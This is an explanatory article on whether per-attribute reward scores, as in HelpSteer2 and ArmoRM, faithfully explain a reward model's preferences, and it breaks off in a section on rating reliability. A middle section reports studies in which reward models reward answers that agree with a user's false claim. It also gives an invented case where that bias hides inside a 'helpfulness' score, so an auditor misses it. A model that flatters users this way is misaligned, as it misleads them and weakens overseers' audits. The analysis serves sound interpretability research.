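# Do attribute-by-attribute reward scores explain what a reward model prefers?

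## What does a reward score split by attribute claim to explain?

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes in a prompt and a response and returns a number for how good the response is. It is usually adapted from a large language model. AI developers use these numbers to train chatbots and to pick the best of several candidate answers. Most reward models return only this number. Some also score the response on named attributes, such as helpfulness, correctness and coherence, and compute the final number as a weighted sum of those scores. Anyone can then look up which attribute put one response ahead of another. To judge whether that attribute is the real reason for the preference, we need to know exactly what this explanation implies, which is more than it first appears.

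### Where the single number comes from

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) set out the method that made reward models common. The OpenAI team hired 40 contractors, who first wrote example answers for the language model GPT-3 to imitate. The contractors then ranked several outputs for the same prompt, and the team trained a reward model on rankings from about 33,000 prompts to predict which output a contractor would prefer. Finally, a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the language model so that its outputs earned higher scores. Raters preferred the trained model's outputs to those of the original GPT-3, even when the trained model was over 100 times smaller.

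This procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is now only one of several stages that follow a model's initial training (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). Another stage rewards answers that a program can check, such as the solution to a sum. Developers use reward models where no such check exists, for style and for preferences that are hard to write down. They also use reward models without reinforcement learning, by generating several answers and keeping the one with the highest score.

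The training data contain comparisons, while the model has to output a number. The Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that also serves to rate sports teams from their match results, connects the two. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of responses A and B, then

P(a judge prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) derives this formula from a model of a noisy judge. The judge perceives the true worth of each response plus a random error, and picks the response with the larger sum. If the errors are independent draws from the standard Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve, the formula gives the exact probability of each choice. Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being picked. The higher-scoring response has a 73% chance if the gap is 1 and an 88% chance if the gap is 2. During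 training, the developer adjusts the reward model to make the observed choices as probable as possible, which pushes the score of each chosen response above the score of the rejected one.

The formula uses only the difference between scores. As Lambert points out, adding the same constant to every score changes no prediction, so a score of 3.6 is meaningful only in comparison with another response's score. Zeng and colleagues add that preference data do not, in general, determine a unique best-fitting reward function. An easy remedy for the total score is to set one reference response's score to a fixed value. The ambiguity is harder to remove when the total is split into attribute scores.

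*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) notes that comparing two scores shows which response scored higher but not which features of the text caused the difference. *HelpSteer* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023) observed that the open preference datasets of the time likewise recorded which response people preferred but not why, so a model could learn to favour long answers simply because the preferred ones tended to be long.

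### Splitting the score

HelpSteer's remedy was to have people rate each response separately on five attributes, from 0 to 4. Correctness meant including all the pertinent facts without errors, and coherence meant consistency and clarity of expression. The other attributes were complexity, verbosity and overall helpfulness. A reward model can learn to predict ratings like these with a separate small output layer, or head, for each attribute. It then multiplies each predicted score r_k by a weight w_k and adds up the results:

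R = w_1·r_1 + w_2·r_2 + … + w_K·r_K

When the model compares A with B, the contribution of attribute k is its weight times the difference between the two scores:

contribution of k = w_k · (r_k(A) − r_k(B))

The contributions of all the attributes add up to the gap R(A) − R(B), which the Bradley–Terry formula turns into a preference. Here is an invented comparison.

| Attribute | Weight | Score of A | Score of B | Contribution |
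|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.5 | 3.6 | 3.0 | 0.30 |
| Correctness | 0.3 | 3.5 | 2.8 | 0.21 |
| Coherence | 0.2 | 3.8 | 3.8 | 0.00 |
| Total | | 3.61 | 3.10 | 0.51 |

A gap of 0.51 corresponds to a 62% chance that a judge would pick A. Helpfulness accounts for 59% of the gap and correctness for the other 41%. The natural summary is that the model "prefers A mainly for helpfulness", where "prefers" means that it gives A the higher score.

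Summaries of this kind are the main appeal of such models. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, introduced ArmoRM, a reward model with 19 attribute scores and weights that vary with the prompt. In their hypothetical example, a high score is due 40% to helpfulness and 60% to length. A developer who saw that split would know that the model favours long answers, and could then make the score depend entirely on helpfulness. The split would also let people check whether the model weighs attributes as they do. In a recent and much more detailed version, *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) turned Anthropic's document on how its Claude models should behave into 329 separately scored criteria. Their reward is a weighted sum of the scores on the 89 criteria that matter in their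 experiments, and a developer can inspect and change the weights.

The 40/60 illustration has a problem because it divides up the score of a single response. Coherence makes up 21% of A's total in the table (0.76 out of 3.61), but it plays no part in the preference because B is exactly as coherent. If the model added 10 to every coherence score, every comparison would come out the same, but coherence would make up 49% of A's total. Shares of a single score therefore depend on where each attribute's scale starts. Contributions to the gap between two scores are a better candidate for an explanation because they don't depend on this.

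### Five claims in one sentence

"The model prefers A mainly for helpfulness" sounds like one statement. Someone who acts on it relies on at least five:

1. The parts add up to the total. The gap of 0.51 is 0.30 plus 0.21 plus 0, with nothing left over.
2. Each score tracks its named attribute. Responses that are in fact more helpful get higher helpfulness scores.
3. Each score tracks only that attribute. The helpfulness score does not also climb with length, confident tone or agreement with the user.
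4. The weights show what mattered. Helpfulness carries a weight of 0.5 because the preferences really do depend on it that much.
5. Changing the attribute would change the preference as stated. If B were as helpful as A and otherwise the same, the gap would shrink by 0.30.

The first claim is that the weighted attribute scores add up to the final score, and this holds for ArmoRM. In *Absolute-Rating Multi-Objective Reward Model*, the page that accompanies the released model, Wang, Xiong and colleagues include a short program that computes the weighted sum of the 19 scores and confirms that it matches the final score to within a thousandth. Any model with this architecture would pass this check, even if its heads were mislabeled. For example, swapping the labels "helpfulness" and "correctness" in the table would leave the sum at 0.51.

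The same page illustrates the claim that scores track their attributes with one response, a list of synonyms for "beautiful". Human raters had given it 3, 3, 4, 2 and 2 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, and ArmoRM predicted about 2.8, 2.9, 3.5, 1.4 and 1.3. The predictions are fairly close on this example, but that doesn't show whether each score tracks only its own attribute. Longer answers often contain more useful detail, so a head that partly measured length would also agree with people's helpfulness ratings much of the time. It would score padded answers too high, but that error could easily be hidden in an average over ordinary data.

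Weights are even easier to misread, because an attribute's contribution to the reward is its weight multiplied by its score. For the same question about synonyms, the largest of ArmoRM's 19 weights is on code complexity, at 0.199, followed in magnitude by verbosity at −0.109 and instruction following at 0.079. Yet code complexity would not affect which response ArmoRM prefers if both responses had the same score on it. When two attribute scores nearly always move together, the preference data also cannot determine how to divide the weight between them.

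The last claim is the one people act on, and anyone with access to the model can test it. Suppose an editor corrects B's factual errors until its correctness score reaches 4.0, the top of the scale, and changes nothing else. According to the table, the gap should fall by 0.36, to 0.15. A would still win, which implies that fact-checking alone could never put B ahead. If the editor fixes the facts and B overtakes A, something in the table was wrong. Perhaps the helpfulness score rose along with correctness, in which case the model's scores do not allow an edit that leaves B "otherwise the same".

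### Faithful and plausible explanations

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) calls an explanation plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. An explanation can be either one without the other. In the paper's example, a judge sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the program's real reasoning. If the explanation is convincing but wrong, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation.

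Attribute scores are plausible almost by design, because their names come from the words people use to judge answers. But Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human approval cannot show that an explanation is faithful, because anyone who already knew how the model worked would not need the explanation. They argue that users making better decisions is weak evidence of faithfulness too. In their example, a system highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust answers with sensible-looking highlights and would make better decisions, although the highlights had nothing to do with how the system worked.

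They also reject the idea that a model can be interpretable simply because of how its designers built it. This applies directly to weighted sums, because building the sum into the model doesn't establish what each term means. Suppose a second invented model gives every response the same total as the model in the table but divides that total differently, so that A scores 3.3 on helpfulness and 4.0 on correctness while the other scores stay the same. The gap is still 0.51, but helpfulness now contributes 0.15 and correctness 0.36, so this model "prefers A mainly for correctness". A chatbot trained with either model would receive exactly the same rewards.

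The explanation would fail one test here that Jacovi and Goldberg found in use, which counts a method as unfaithful if it gives different explanations for models that make the same decisions. The test assumes that models with the same outputs must reason in the same way, and Jacovi and Goldberg leave open whether that assumption is valid. A defender of attribute scores can fairly reply that the two models might reach the same totals by different routes, each of them correctly described. But checking whether the models do work differently requires looking inside them or editing the responses and watching the scores, because both tables add up perfectly and so can't settle the question.

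Explanations that sound right often fail the editing test. He and colleagues asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to name the behaviours that had made one response outscore another under three different reward models. They then wrote each behaviour into the losing response and took it out of the winning one. Only 35% to 38% of the named behaviours moved the score in the expected direction both times. Clumsy rewriting may have caused some of the failures, but probably not most of them, since an explainer that He and colleagues trained on the results of such edits reached up to 48% on the same test. These were free-text explanations and not attribute scores, so the figures are not evidence about ArmoRM, but they show that a convincing account of a reward model can be far from correct.

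Faithfulness also comes in degrees. Jacovi and Goldberg expect no explanation of a complex model to be right on every input, and propose asking whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given task or kind of input. A set of attribute scores might explain a reward model's preferences well on maths questions and poorly on requests for advice.

### What people do with the explanation

Developers can use a faithful explanation to find something to fix. Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch (2024), in *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP*, list the main uses: finding shortcuts in the training data, locating a model's weaknesses, and helping people judge when to trust its output. Gaebler and colleagues, for example, fitted weights to an AI judge's preferences and found that the resulting reward encouraged sycophancy, meaning that it favoured answers that bend to the user's stated opinion.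 They changed the reward to penalise this and used it to train language models, whose answers then depended much less on the user's opinion, even on topics left out of the training. There was already some reason to trust the label "sycophancy", because the scoring compared each response with new ones written after the user's opinion had been removed from the prompt.

Sycophancy is also an example of what a label can hide. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five reward models for it on questions where each model scored the right answer highest when the user offered no opinion. Once the user suggested an answer, all five showed a statistically significant bias towards it. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) used public reward models to score 64 responses that agreed with a user's misconception and 64 that corrected it, for each of many prompts. The agreeing responses had the higher average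 score on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts.

Suppose the same pull sits inside the invented model's helpfulness head. The user has made a false claim, A goes along with it, B corrects it, and the head gives A 0.6 extra points for going along. Without that bonus, the two responses would tie on helpfulness at 3.0. The table would look the same as above, with 0.30 next to "helpfulness", and its arithmetic would still be correct. An auditor looking for sycophancy would find no such row and might well approve the model. Lyu and colleagues describe the same danger in models that predict reoffending, college admission and creditworthiness, where an unfaithful explanation can hide the model's reliance on race or gender. A developer who wanted more helpful answers might raise the helpfulness weight from 0.5 to 0.7, which would also raise the reward for agreeing with a false claim from 0.30 to 0.42.

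## How are the attribute scores and their weights produced?

A head gets its name from the ratings it learned to predict, so finding out what a "helpfulness" score contains means following its training step by step. Two reward models from 2024 cover the main options. NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 reward model predicts five human ratings and adds up three of them with fixed weights. ArmoRM predicts 19 ratings, at least ten of them from AI judges, and changes the weights from prompt to prompt. (The first authors of the two papers, Zhilin Wang and Haoxiang Wang, are different people.)

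### HelpSteer2: human ratings and a fixed sum

*HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) is a dataset of 10,681 prompts, mostly from conversations that ChatGPT users had shared online, with two responses to each. About 1,000 annotators in the United States rated the responses on the same scale and five attributes as in the original HelpSteer, with at least three people rating each response. They rated the two responses to a prompt one after the other, so that a much better answer would get a clearly higher number. If the helpfulness ratings for a response were more than 2 points apart, two more people rated it, and the team kept the ratings of the three annotators who agreed best. In total, the team discarded about half of all annotations.

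Even so, annotators agreed much more about some attributes than others. The team measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The final kappa was 0.79 for both helpfulness and correctness, 0.55 for verbosity, and 0.43 for both coherence and complexity. The coherence head therefore had a much noisier target than the helpfulness head. Because the annotators lacked coding expertise, the team filtered out prompts that contained code. The model's helpfulness scores for computer programs are therefore extrapolated from ratings of other kinds of answers.

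The heads sit on top of a language model, called the backbone, which builds up a long list of numbers, the feature vector, at each position in a text. HelpSteer2's model uses the vector at the end of the response, which by then can reflect the prompt and everything in the response. Each of the five heads multiplies every number in that vector by a multiplier of its own and adds up the results. If f is the feature vector and u_k is the list of multipliers for attribute k, the score is

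r_k = u_k · f

Training adjusts the multipliers and the backbone to minimize the squared error (r_k − y_k)², where r_k is the predicted score and y_k is the annotators' rating. If annotators rated a response 4, a prediction of 3.2 has a squared error of 0.64, and a prediction of 3.6 has a squared error of 0.16.

Ratings also fix the scale of the scores, which comparisons don't do. Wang and colleagues point out that a Bradley–Terry model's scores could even have a different constant offset for every prompt, so a response that scores 4 on one prompt is not necessarily better than a response that scores 2 on another.

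The NVIDIA team also argues that predicting verbosity separately helps the model tell long answers from good ones. This is only partly convincing, because squared error trains the helpfulness head only to match the helpfulness ratings. If longer answers tend to get higher helpfulness ratings, the head becomes more accurate by responding to length, whatever the verbosity head does. This is a small problem in HelpSteer2, where the two ratings are almost uncorrelated (0.06), but the design does not prevent it on other data.

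The last step is to turn five scores into one:

R = 0.65·helpfulness + 0.8·correctness + 0.45·coherence

Complexity and verbosity get zero weight. The team chose the weights after training the heads, picking those that best separated preferred from rejected responses on RewardBench, a public test of reward models. With these weights, invented response A from the earlier table leads B by 0.95, with 0.56 from correctness and 0.39 from helpfulness. The attribute scores are the same as before, but A now wins "mainly for correctness".

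The choice affected training because the team used the total to pick the best and worst of ten answers to each of 20,000 prompts, then trained a chatbot to prefer the best. The team also used the total as the reward in reinforcement learning.

### ArmoRM: 19 heads on a ready-made backbone

Wang and colleagues took ArmoRM's backbone from an existing reward model, an 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 that members of the same group had trained with the Bradley–Terry formula. They then froze the backbone, so later stages could not change its features. Fitting the heads took little computation. The team ran the rated responses through the backbone, saved the feature vectors, and fitted the multipliers with a standard linear regression program on an ordinary processor.

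Freezing the features limits what ArmoRM's heads can measure. In the HelpSteer2 model, training on the ratings could change the features. ArmoRM's heads use features that earlier training had tuned only to distinguish preferred responses from rejected ones. If that training merged the features for accuracy and polish, no linear head could separate them.

The ratings came from eight datasets, listed here with the 19 attributes.

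| Dataset | Size | Attributes | Who gave the ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 35,000 | Helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity, verbosity | People |
| UltraFeedback | 240,000 | Overall score, instruction following, truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness | AI (GPT-4) |
| BeaverTails-30k | 30,000 | Safe or unsafe | People |
| CodeUltraFeedback | 50,000 | Code complexity, style, explanation, instruction following, readability | AI |
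| Prometheus | 200,000 | Score | Not stated |
| Argilla-Capybara | 15,000 | Overall quality | Not stated |
| Argilla-OpenOrca | 13,000 | JudgeLM score | Not stated |
| Argilla-Math-Preference | 2,400 | Instruction following (shared with UltraFeedback) | Not stated |

Wang and colleagues identify the raters only for HelpSteer and UltraFeedback. The title of the BeaverTails paper mentions human preferences, and the title of the CodeUltraFeedback paper mentions a language model as judge, which identifies the raters for those two datasets.

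Four of the 19 attributes (the UltraFeedback overall score, the Prometheus score, the Capybara overall quality and the JudgeLM score) do not refer to any particular quality. If one of them contributes most to a preference, the explanation amounts to "the model prefers A because A is better". Other attributes overlap. One helpfulness score is based on human ratings and another on GPT-4's, and HelpSteer's correctness is close to UltraFeedback's truthfulness. The team kept such pairs separate because different judges had followed different instructions. That is sensible, but a user who asks how much helpfulness mattered will get two answers.

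Each dataset has ratings only for its own attributes, so a HelpSteer response comes with five ratings and 14 blanks. The team rescaled all ratings to lie between 0 and 1 and left the blanks out of the error. With a frozen backbone, this is the same as running 19 separate regressions, because each head has its own multipliers and no head affects another's error. The code complexity head, for example, was trained only on CodeUltraFeedback, but the finished model computes a code complexity score for every response, including recipes and poems.

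### A gating network that reads only the prompt

Wang and colleagues considered fixed weights too rigid. They thought safety should get a large weight when a prompt invites a dangerous answer, while helpfulness should get more weight for a maths problem. ArmoRM therefore has a gating network, which takes the feature vector at the end of the prompt and outputs 19 weights. A final softmax makes the weights positive and add up to 1. For example, it would turn raw outputs of 2, 1 and 0 into weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

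The backbone processes text from left to right, so the feature vector at the end of the prompt can't depend on the response that follows. Any two responses to the same prompt therefore get the same weights, which makes the gap between their rewards easier to explain. If the weights could change with the response, part of the gap between A and B would come from the change in weights, and it would be unclear which attribute was responsible for that part.

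Wang and colleagues trained the gating network only on preferences, using ten datasets of response pairs and keeping the backbone and heads frozen. Training raised the probability that the Bradley–Terry formula gives to the observed choices. Because the scores lie roughly between 0 and 1, the gaps between responses are small, so the formula multiplies each gap by an adjustable factor that starts at 100. With a factor of 100, a gap of 0.01 between two total scores gives a 73% chance that a judge picks the higher-scoring response. Training took less than ten minutes on a single graphics card.

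The gating network was trained without labels showing which attributes matter for which prompts. Each training example contained a prompt, two sets of scores and the winner, and any weights that put the winner ahead were good enough. Three of the ten datasets (SHP, HH-RLHF and PRM-Phase-2) have no counterpart among the eight with attribute ratings, so the scores for those responses were never checked against ratings. The network is also far more flexible than the heads. With three hidden layers of 1,024 units each, it has about 6.3 million adjustable parameters, compared with about 78,000 in all 19 heads together.

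This helps explain why, for the question about synonyms of "beautiful", the largest weight went to code complexity, a score trained only on CodeUltraFeedback. One prompt doesn't prove that the weights are usually odd, but a network trained only to predict winners can give a large weight to any score that helps, even one whose name is irrelevant to the prompt.

### The verbosity correction

ArmoRM has one more step between the heads and the total. Wang and colleagues found that most of the attribute scores rise with verbosity. Weights that can't be negative do not help with this, because a positive mixture of scores that all favour long answers will favour long answers too. So the team subtracts a multiple of the verbosity score from every attribute score:

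r_i' = r_i − λ_i · r_verbose

The number λ_i is chosen so that the corrected score has zero correlation with verbosity across a reference dataset, for which the team used UltraFeedback. With the ordinary Pearson correlation, λ_i has a simple formula. Zero correlation means zero covariance, and

Cov(r_i − λ_i·r_verbose, r_verbose) = Cov(r_i, r_verbose) − λ_i·Var(r_verbose)

Setting this to zero gives

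λ_i = Cov(r_i, r_verbose) / Var(r_verbose)

With ordinary (Pearson) correlation, λ is the slope of the best-fitting straight line that predicts attribute i from verbosity. If the helpfulness score rises by 0.6 on average when the verbosity score rises by 1, then λ is 0.6, and the corrected score keeps only the part of helpfulness that verbosity doesn't predict. ArmoRM instead uses the Spearman correlation, which compares rank orders. Changing λ changes the ranks, so there is no equally simple formula, and a program has to search for the right value.

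The correlation is zero on average over UltraFeedback, but may not be zero for a particular kind of prompt. The correlation is with the verbosity head's score, not the number of words, so any preference for length that the head doesn't capture remains after the correction. The correction also lowers the scores of answers that are longer because they contain more useful material.

For the explanation, the important question is where verbosity ends up. Writing g_i for the weight from the gating network, the total is

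R = Σ g_i·r_i' = Σ g_i·r_i − (Σ g_i·λ_i)·r_verbose

Verbosity therefore enters the total through every corrected score, with a combined coefficient of −Σ g_i·λ_i. The gating network also gives verbosity its own weight, which can't be negative. A reader who looked only at that weight would think that the model rewards verbose answers or ignores verbosity, even when the net effect of the verbosity score is a penalty.

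If the correction also applies to the verbosity score, only λ = 1 works, because the corrected score still rises with verbosity at smaller values of λ and falls with it at larger ones. At λ = 1 the corrected verbosity score is zero for every response, so the weight that the gating network gives it has no effect. If the correction does not apply to the verbosity score, that score's weight partly offsets the penalty.

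The released code is compatible with either treatment because it multiplies the 19 scores by a table of numbers stored in the model file rather than calculating the correction itself. Anyone who downloads the model can print the entry that links verbosity to itself, which is 0 if the correction applies to verbosity and 1 if it doesn't. The example program by Wang and colleagues collects all the terms before it displays the weights, so it shows a verbosity weight of −0.109 for the question about synonyms. That minus sign must come from the correction, since the gating network can't output a negative number.

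The breakdown of a score difference depends heavily on how the terms are grouped, as an invented example shows. Suppose the gating network gives helpfulness a weight of 0.5, correctness 0.3 and verbosity 0.2, and the values of λ are 0.6, 0.4 and 1. Response A scores 0.80 on helpfulness, 0.70 on correctness and 0.60 on verbosity. Response B scores 0.70, 0.70 and 0.40. The table breaks down A's total minus B's in two ways.

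| Attribute | Weight on corrected score | Contribution | Weight on raw score | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.5 | −0.010 | 0.5 | +0.050 |
| Correctness | 0.3 | −0.024 | 0.3 | 0.000 |
| Verbosity | 0.2 | 0.000 | −0.42 | −0.084 |
| Total | | −0.034 | | −0.034 |

B wins by 0.034 with either the corrected or the raw scores. With the corrected scores, B wins mainly on correctness, although the correctness head gave both responses exactly 0.70. With the raw scores, B wins because it is less verbose, and A is ahead on helpfulness. The raw-score explanation is much easier to understand, but both add up exactly to the 0.034 margin.

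### Why exact addition proves so little

The same problem exists without any verbosity correction. For a fixed prompt, the weights are constants, and every attribute score is a weighted sum of the same features. There are 4,096 of them, according to the configuration file from RLHFlow, the group that released ArmoRM. A weighted sum of weighted sums is just another weighted sum. If c_i is the final weight on raw score i, then

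R = Σ c_i·(u_i · f) = (Σ c_i·u_i) · f = v · f

A single list of 4,096 multipliers, v, determines how the total depends on the response. The 19 heads together contain 77,824 multipliers, so many different sets of heads produce the same v.

A different split with the same v is easy to construct. For any list d of 4,096 numbers, adding d/c_1 to the first head's multipliers and subtracting d/c_2 from the second's leaves v unchanged. The first attribute's contribution rises by d · f and the second's falls by the same amount. If d · f measures confident tone, this moves the credit for confident tone from the second attribute to the first without changing any response's total. Since d can be any list of that length, there are infinitely many of these splits.

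It might seem that looking at many prompts would rule out the alternatives, because a trade that balances under one set of weights won't balance under another. This would be right if the gating network had to stay the same, but it can change too. Suppose that on every prompt it moved a tenth of helpfulness's weight to correctness, so that 0.5 and 0.3 became 0.45 and 0.35. Now replace the helpfulness score with

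(r_helpfulness − 0.1·r_correctness) / 0.9

and leave the correctness score alone. The new weights are still positive and still add up to 1. Multiplying everything out shows that the total for every response to every prompt is exactly what it was. Any other fraction below one would have worked as well as a tenth.

The names of the parts therefore have to come from outside the sum, and in both models they come from the ratings. The only reason to call the original score "helpfulness" is that it would predict helpfulness ratings better than the altered one. That is a decent reason, but a head that partly measured length could also predict those ratings well. The verbosity correction further weakens the link between the name and the ratings, because nobody rated responses for "helpfulness minus 0.6 times verbosity".

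### What the ArmoRM team tested

Wang and colleagues evaluated ArmoRM on RewardBench, which has 2,985 prompts, each with a preferred and a rejected response. A reward model gets a pair right if it gives the preferred response the higher score, so random guessing would get 50%. The overall result is a weighted average over five categories, in which Prior Sets, a group of older test sets, counts half as much as each of the others. The first column of results is for the Bradley–Terry model that supplied ArmoRM's backbone.

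| Category | Bradley–Terry, one score | ArmoRM, fixed weights | ArmoRM, gating network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 83.6 | 84.9 | 89.0 |
| Chat | 99.4 | 99.4 | 96.9 |
| Chat Hard | 65.1 | 62.3 | 76.8 |
| Safety | 87.8 | 90.2 | 92.2 |
| Reasoning | 86.4 | 92.5 | 97.3 |
| Prior Sets | 74.9 | 75.3 | 74.3 |

(The NVIDIA team lists ArmoRM at 90.8 because it leaves out Prior Sets.)

The improvement from 83.6 to 89.0 is substantial for a model of the same size, and it shows that splitting the score doesn't have to make a reward model less accurate. But most of the improvement came with the gating network, which learned from preferences without any information about attributes. The middle column, which Wang and colleagues added in the EMNLP 2024 version, gives ArmoRM's results with 19 attribute scores and one fixed set of weights. With that setup, ArmoRM did only 1.3 points better than the single-score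 model, and it did worse on Chat Hard. The other 4.1 points came with the gating network.

We can't tell from these figures whether the attribute names are right, because RewardBench checks only which total is higher, and every alternative split in the previous section produces identical totals. Testing the heads would require examining each one separately, for example by comparing its predictions with ratings of responses not used in the fitting. The EMNLP paper doesn't include such a test, and its discussion of limitations doesn't address whether the attribute scores measure what they are supposed to. The only published comparison between the heads and human ratings is for a single response about synonyms, on the model's web page.

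Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA set aside 5% of their ratings and kept the model versions with the smallest error on them. Like the ArmoRM team, though, they supported their approach with results for the total reward, which scored 92.0 on RewardBench (without Prior Sets) for a 340-billion-parameter model.

### Decomposed reward models in 2025 and 2026

Newer models have changed both how attributes are scored and how the scores are combined. The ArmoRM group next replaced the weighted sum with a decision tree. This reward model, added in January 2025 to RLHFlow's collection of training code, *RLHF-Reward-Modeling* (2024), scored 95.4 on RewardBench, then the best result on that benchmark. A decision tree compares two responses through a series of threshold tests, such as whether one is ahead on correctness by more than half a point. It can express rules that no weighted sum can, such as ignoring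 verbosity unless the two responses are equally correct. The explanation for a preference is then the path the comparison took through the tree, rather than a set of contributions to add up. The tests still use attribute scores, so a mislabelled score would mislead a reader of the tree just as it would a reader of the sum.

Other developers have replaced the heads with rubrics, where a judge, usually a language model, scores a response separately against each item on a written list of criteria. Gaebler and colleagues' reward, with its 89 weighted criteria, works along these lines. Each score takes its name from the text of its criterion rather than from ratings that a head learned to imitate. A developer can add a criterion by writing a sentence, whereas a new head needs thousands of new ratings. It is also harder to shift credit from one score to another unnoticed, because the scores are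 not all readouts of one feature vector, fitted afterwards. But a judge can be swayed by things the criterion doesn't mention, as a human rater can. The weights in Gaebler and colleagues' reward, like ArmoRM's, also come from a fit to preferences.

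## Why do ratings of helpfulness, correctness and coherence rise and fall together?

A head that reproduced its ratings perfectly would still mix up two attributes if the annotators had. The ratings in both HelpSteer datasets overlap heavily. The table shows the correlation between each attribute's rating and the helpfulness rating, where 1 means that the two rise and fall in perfect step and 0 means no such relationship.

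| Attribute | Correlation with helpfulness, HelpSteer | Correlation with helpfulness, HelpSteer2 | Mean rating out of 4, HelpSteer2 | Standard deviation, HelpSteer2 | Annotator agreement (weighted kappa), HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 1 | 1 | 2.87 | 1.27 | 0.79 |
| Correctness | 0.85 | 0.94 | 2.96 | 1.27 | 0.79 |
| Coherence | 0.63 | 0.50 | 3.64 | 0.65 | 0.43 |
| Complexity | 0.24 | 0.18 | 1.70 | 0.70 | 0.43 |
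| Verbosity | 0.26 | 0.06 | 2.00 | 0.76 | 0.55 |

In HelpSteer2, correctness and helpfulness ratings rise and fall together so closely that they are almost a single rating. The section after next covers how this affects the weights.

Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA used HelpSteer's ratings of correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity to predict its helpfulness ratings, and together the four explained 73.0% of the variation. Correctness alone explains 72.7% (the square of its 0.8525 correlation with helpfulness), so the other three added about 0.3 percentage points. Coherence alone would explain 40%, so almost all of its predictive power must duplicate that of correctness.

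We can work out how much the coherence and correctness ratings must overlap. If x is the correlation between them, adding coherence to correctness raises the explained share by

(0.6348 − 0.8525·x)² / (1 − x²)

This stays within 0.3 points only if x is between about 0.70 and 0.79. That is a high correlation for two qualities that can easily differ, since a response can be clear but factually wrong.

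### Real dependence

Ratings of helpfulness and correctness should overlap somewhat, because a wrong answer is seldom helpful, however well written. HelpSteer's definition of correctness also covers completeness, so a response that leaves out half of what the user needed should lose points on both.

Wang and colleagues attribute the rise from 0.85 to 0.94 to the stronger models that wrote the HelpSteer2 responses. Nearly all of those responses are coherent, they argue, so factual accuracy becomes the main thing that separates a helpful response from an unhelpful one.

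Ratings can also rise and fall together because some writers are better than others at everything being rated. HelpSteer2 includes responses from human writers and from models with 8 billion to 340 billion parameters. The weakest models probably wrote more responses that were both muddled and wrong, which would produce a correlation even if muddled writing never caused an error. Differences between writers can't fully explain the correlation in HelpSteer, where a single model wrote every response.

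In *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), annotators compared 2,205 pairs of chatbot responses in seven languages, choosing the better response or a tie on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality. They preferred one response on one criterion and the other response on another in only 10.2% of the pairs. But 72% of the truthfulness judgements and 95% of the safety judgements were ties, which can't conflict with other judgements. The low rate of conflict therefore reflects how similar the responses were as much as how the annotators judged them.

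### The halo effect

The psychologist Edward Thorndike named the halo effect in 1920, after studying how military officers rated their men. The early textbook *Procedures in employment psychology* gives figures for one judge who rated 137 aviation cadets. The judge's ratings of intelligence correlated at 0.58 with those of leadership, 0.51 with physique and 0.64 with character. Intelligent cadets may well have made better leaders, but it is hard to believe that intelligence predicted physique almost as well. Thorndike concluded that the officers had formed a general opinion of each man and let it influence every rating.

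Thorndike's evidence was that the correlations were too high and too even, which is hard to show because it requires knowing roughly how high they should have been. Psychologists were still arguing about such questions sixty years later. Saal, Downey and Lahey (1980) reviewed research on the quality of ratings and found that researchers disagreed about how to define several kinds of rating error, and disagreed even more about which statistics measured them.

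The HelpSteer datasets have the same problem. A single annotator gave each response all five of its ratings, which is when a halo effect would arise. But nobody knows how strongly correctness and coherence would correlate in these responses if we could measure each separately, so we can't tell from the correlations alone how much of the overlap comes from the halo effect.

### A rating that hardly varies

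Coherence's correlation with helpfulness fell from 0.63 in HelpSteer to 0.50 in HelpSteer2, probably because coherence scores hardly vary in HelpSteer2, where they average 3.64 out of 4, rather than because annotators cared less about coherence. If every response had scored 4, coherence couldn't have correlated with anything, however much annotators valued it.

To separate these two possibilities, we can ask how much higher the helpfulness rating is, on average, when the coherence rating is one point higher. This slope is the correlation multiplied by the standard deviation of helpfulness and divided by the standard deviation of coherence:

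HelpSteer: 0.6348 × 0.9793 / 0.7699 = 0.81

HelpSteer2: 0.4979 × 1.2703 / 0.6491 = 0.97

In HelpSteer2, a one-point increase in coherence went with a slightly larger increase in helpfulness than in HelpSteer, even though the correlation was lower. The comparison is rough because HelpSteer had only one annotator per response. A single annotator's ratings contain more random error, and random error in the coherence ratings makes the increase in helpfulness look smaller.

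Many other datasets have attributes on which most items get the same rating. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) tabulates human ratings from SummEval, a collection of machine-written summaries. On a scale from 1 to 5, people gave 89% of the summaries a 5 for consistency and 88% a 5 for fluency. Ratings this lopsided make it easy for a rater to look accurate. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested several AI judges on a sample of HelpSteer2. A rule that ignored the response and always gave the same ratings exactly matched the human ratings 60% of the time. Three language models that read the responses matched them between 39% and 55% of the time.

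### Correcting for unreliable ratings

Low agreement between annotators also lowers correlations. If part of each coherence rating is random error, that part can't correlate with anything, so the observed correlation understates the real one. Charles Spearman's standard correction divides the observed correlation by the square root of the two ratings' reliabilities multiplied together:

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of one rating × reliability of the other)

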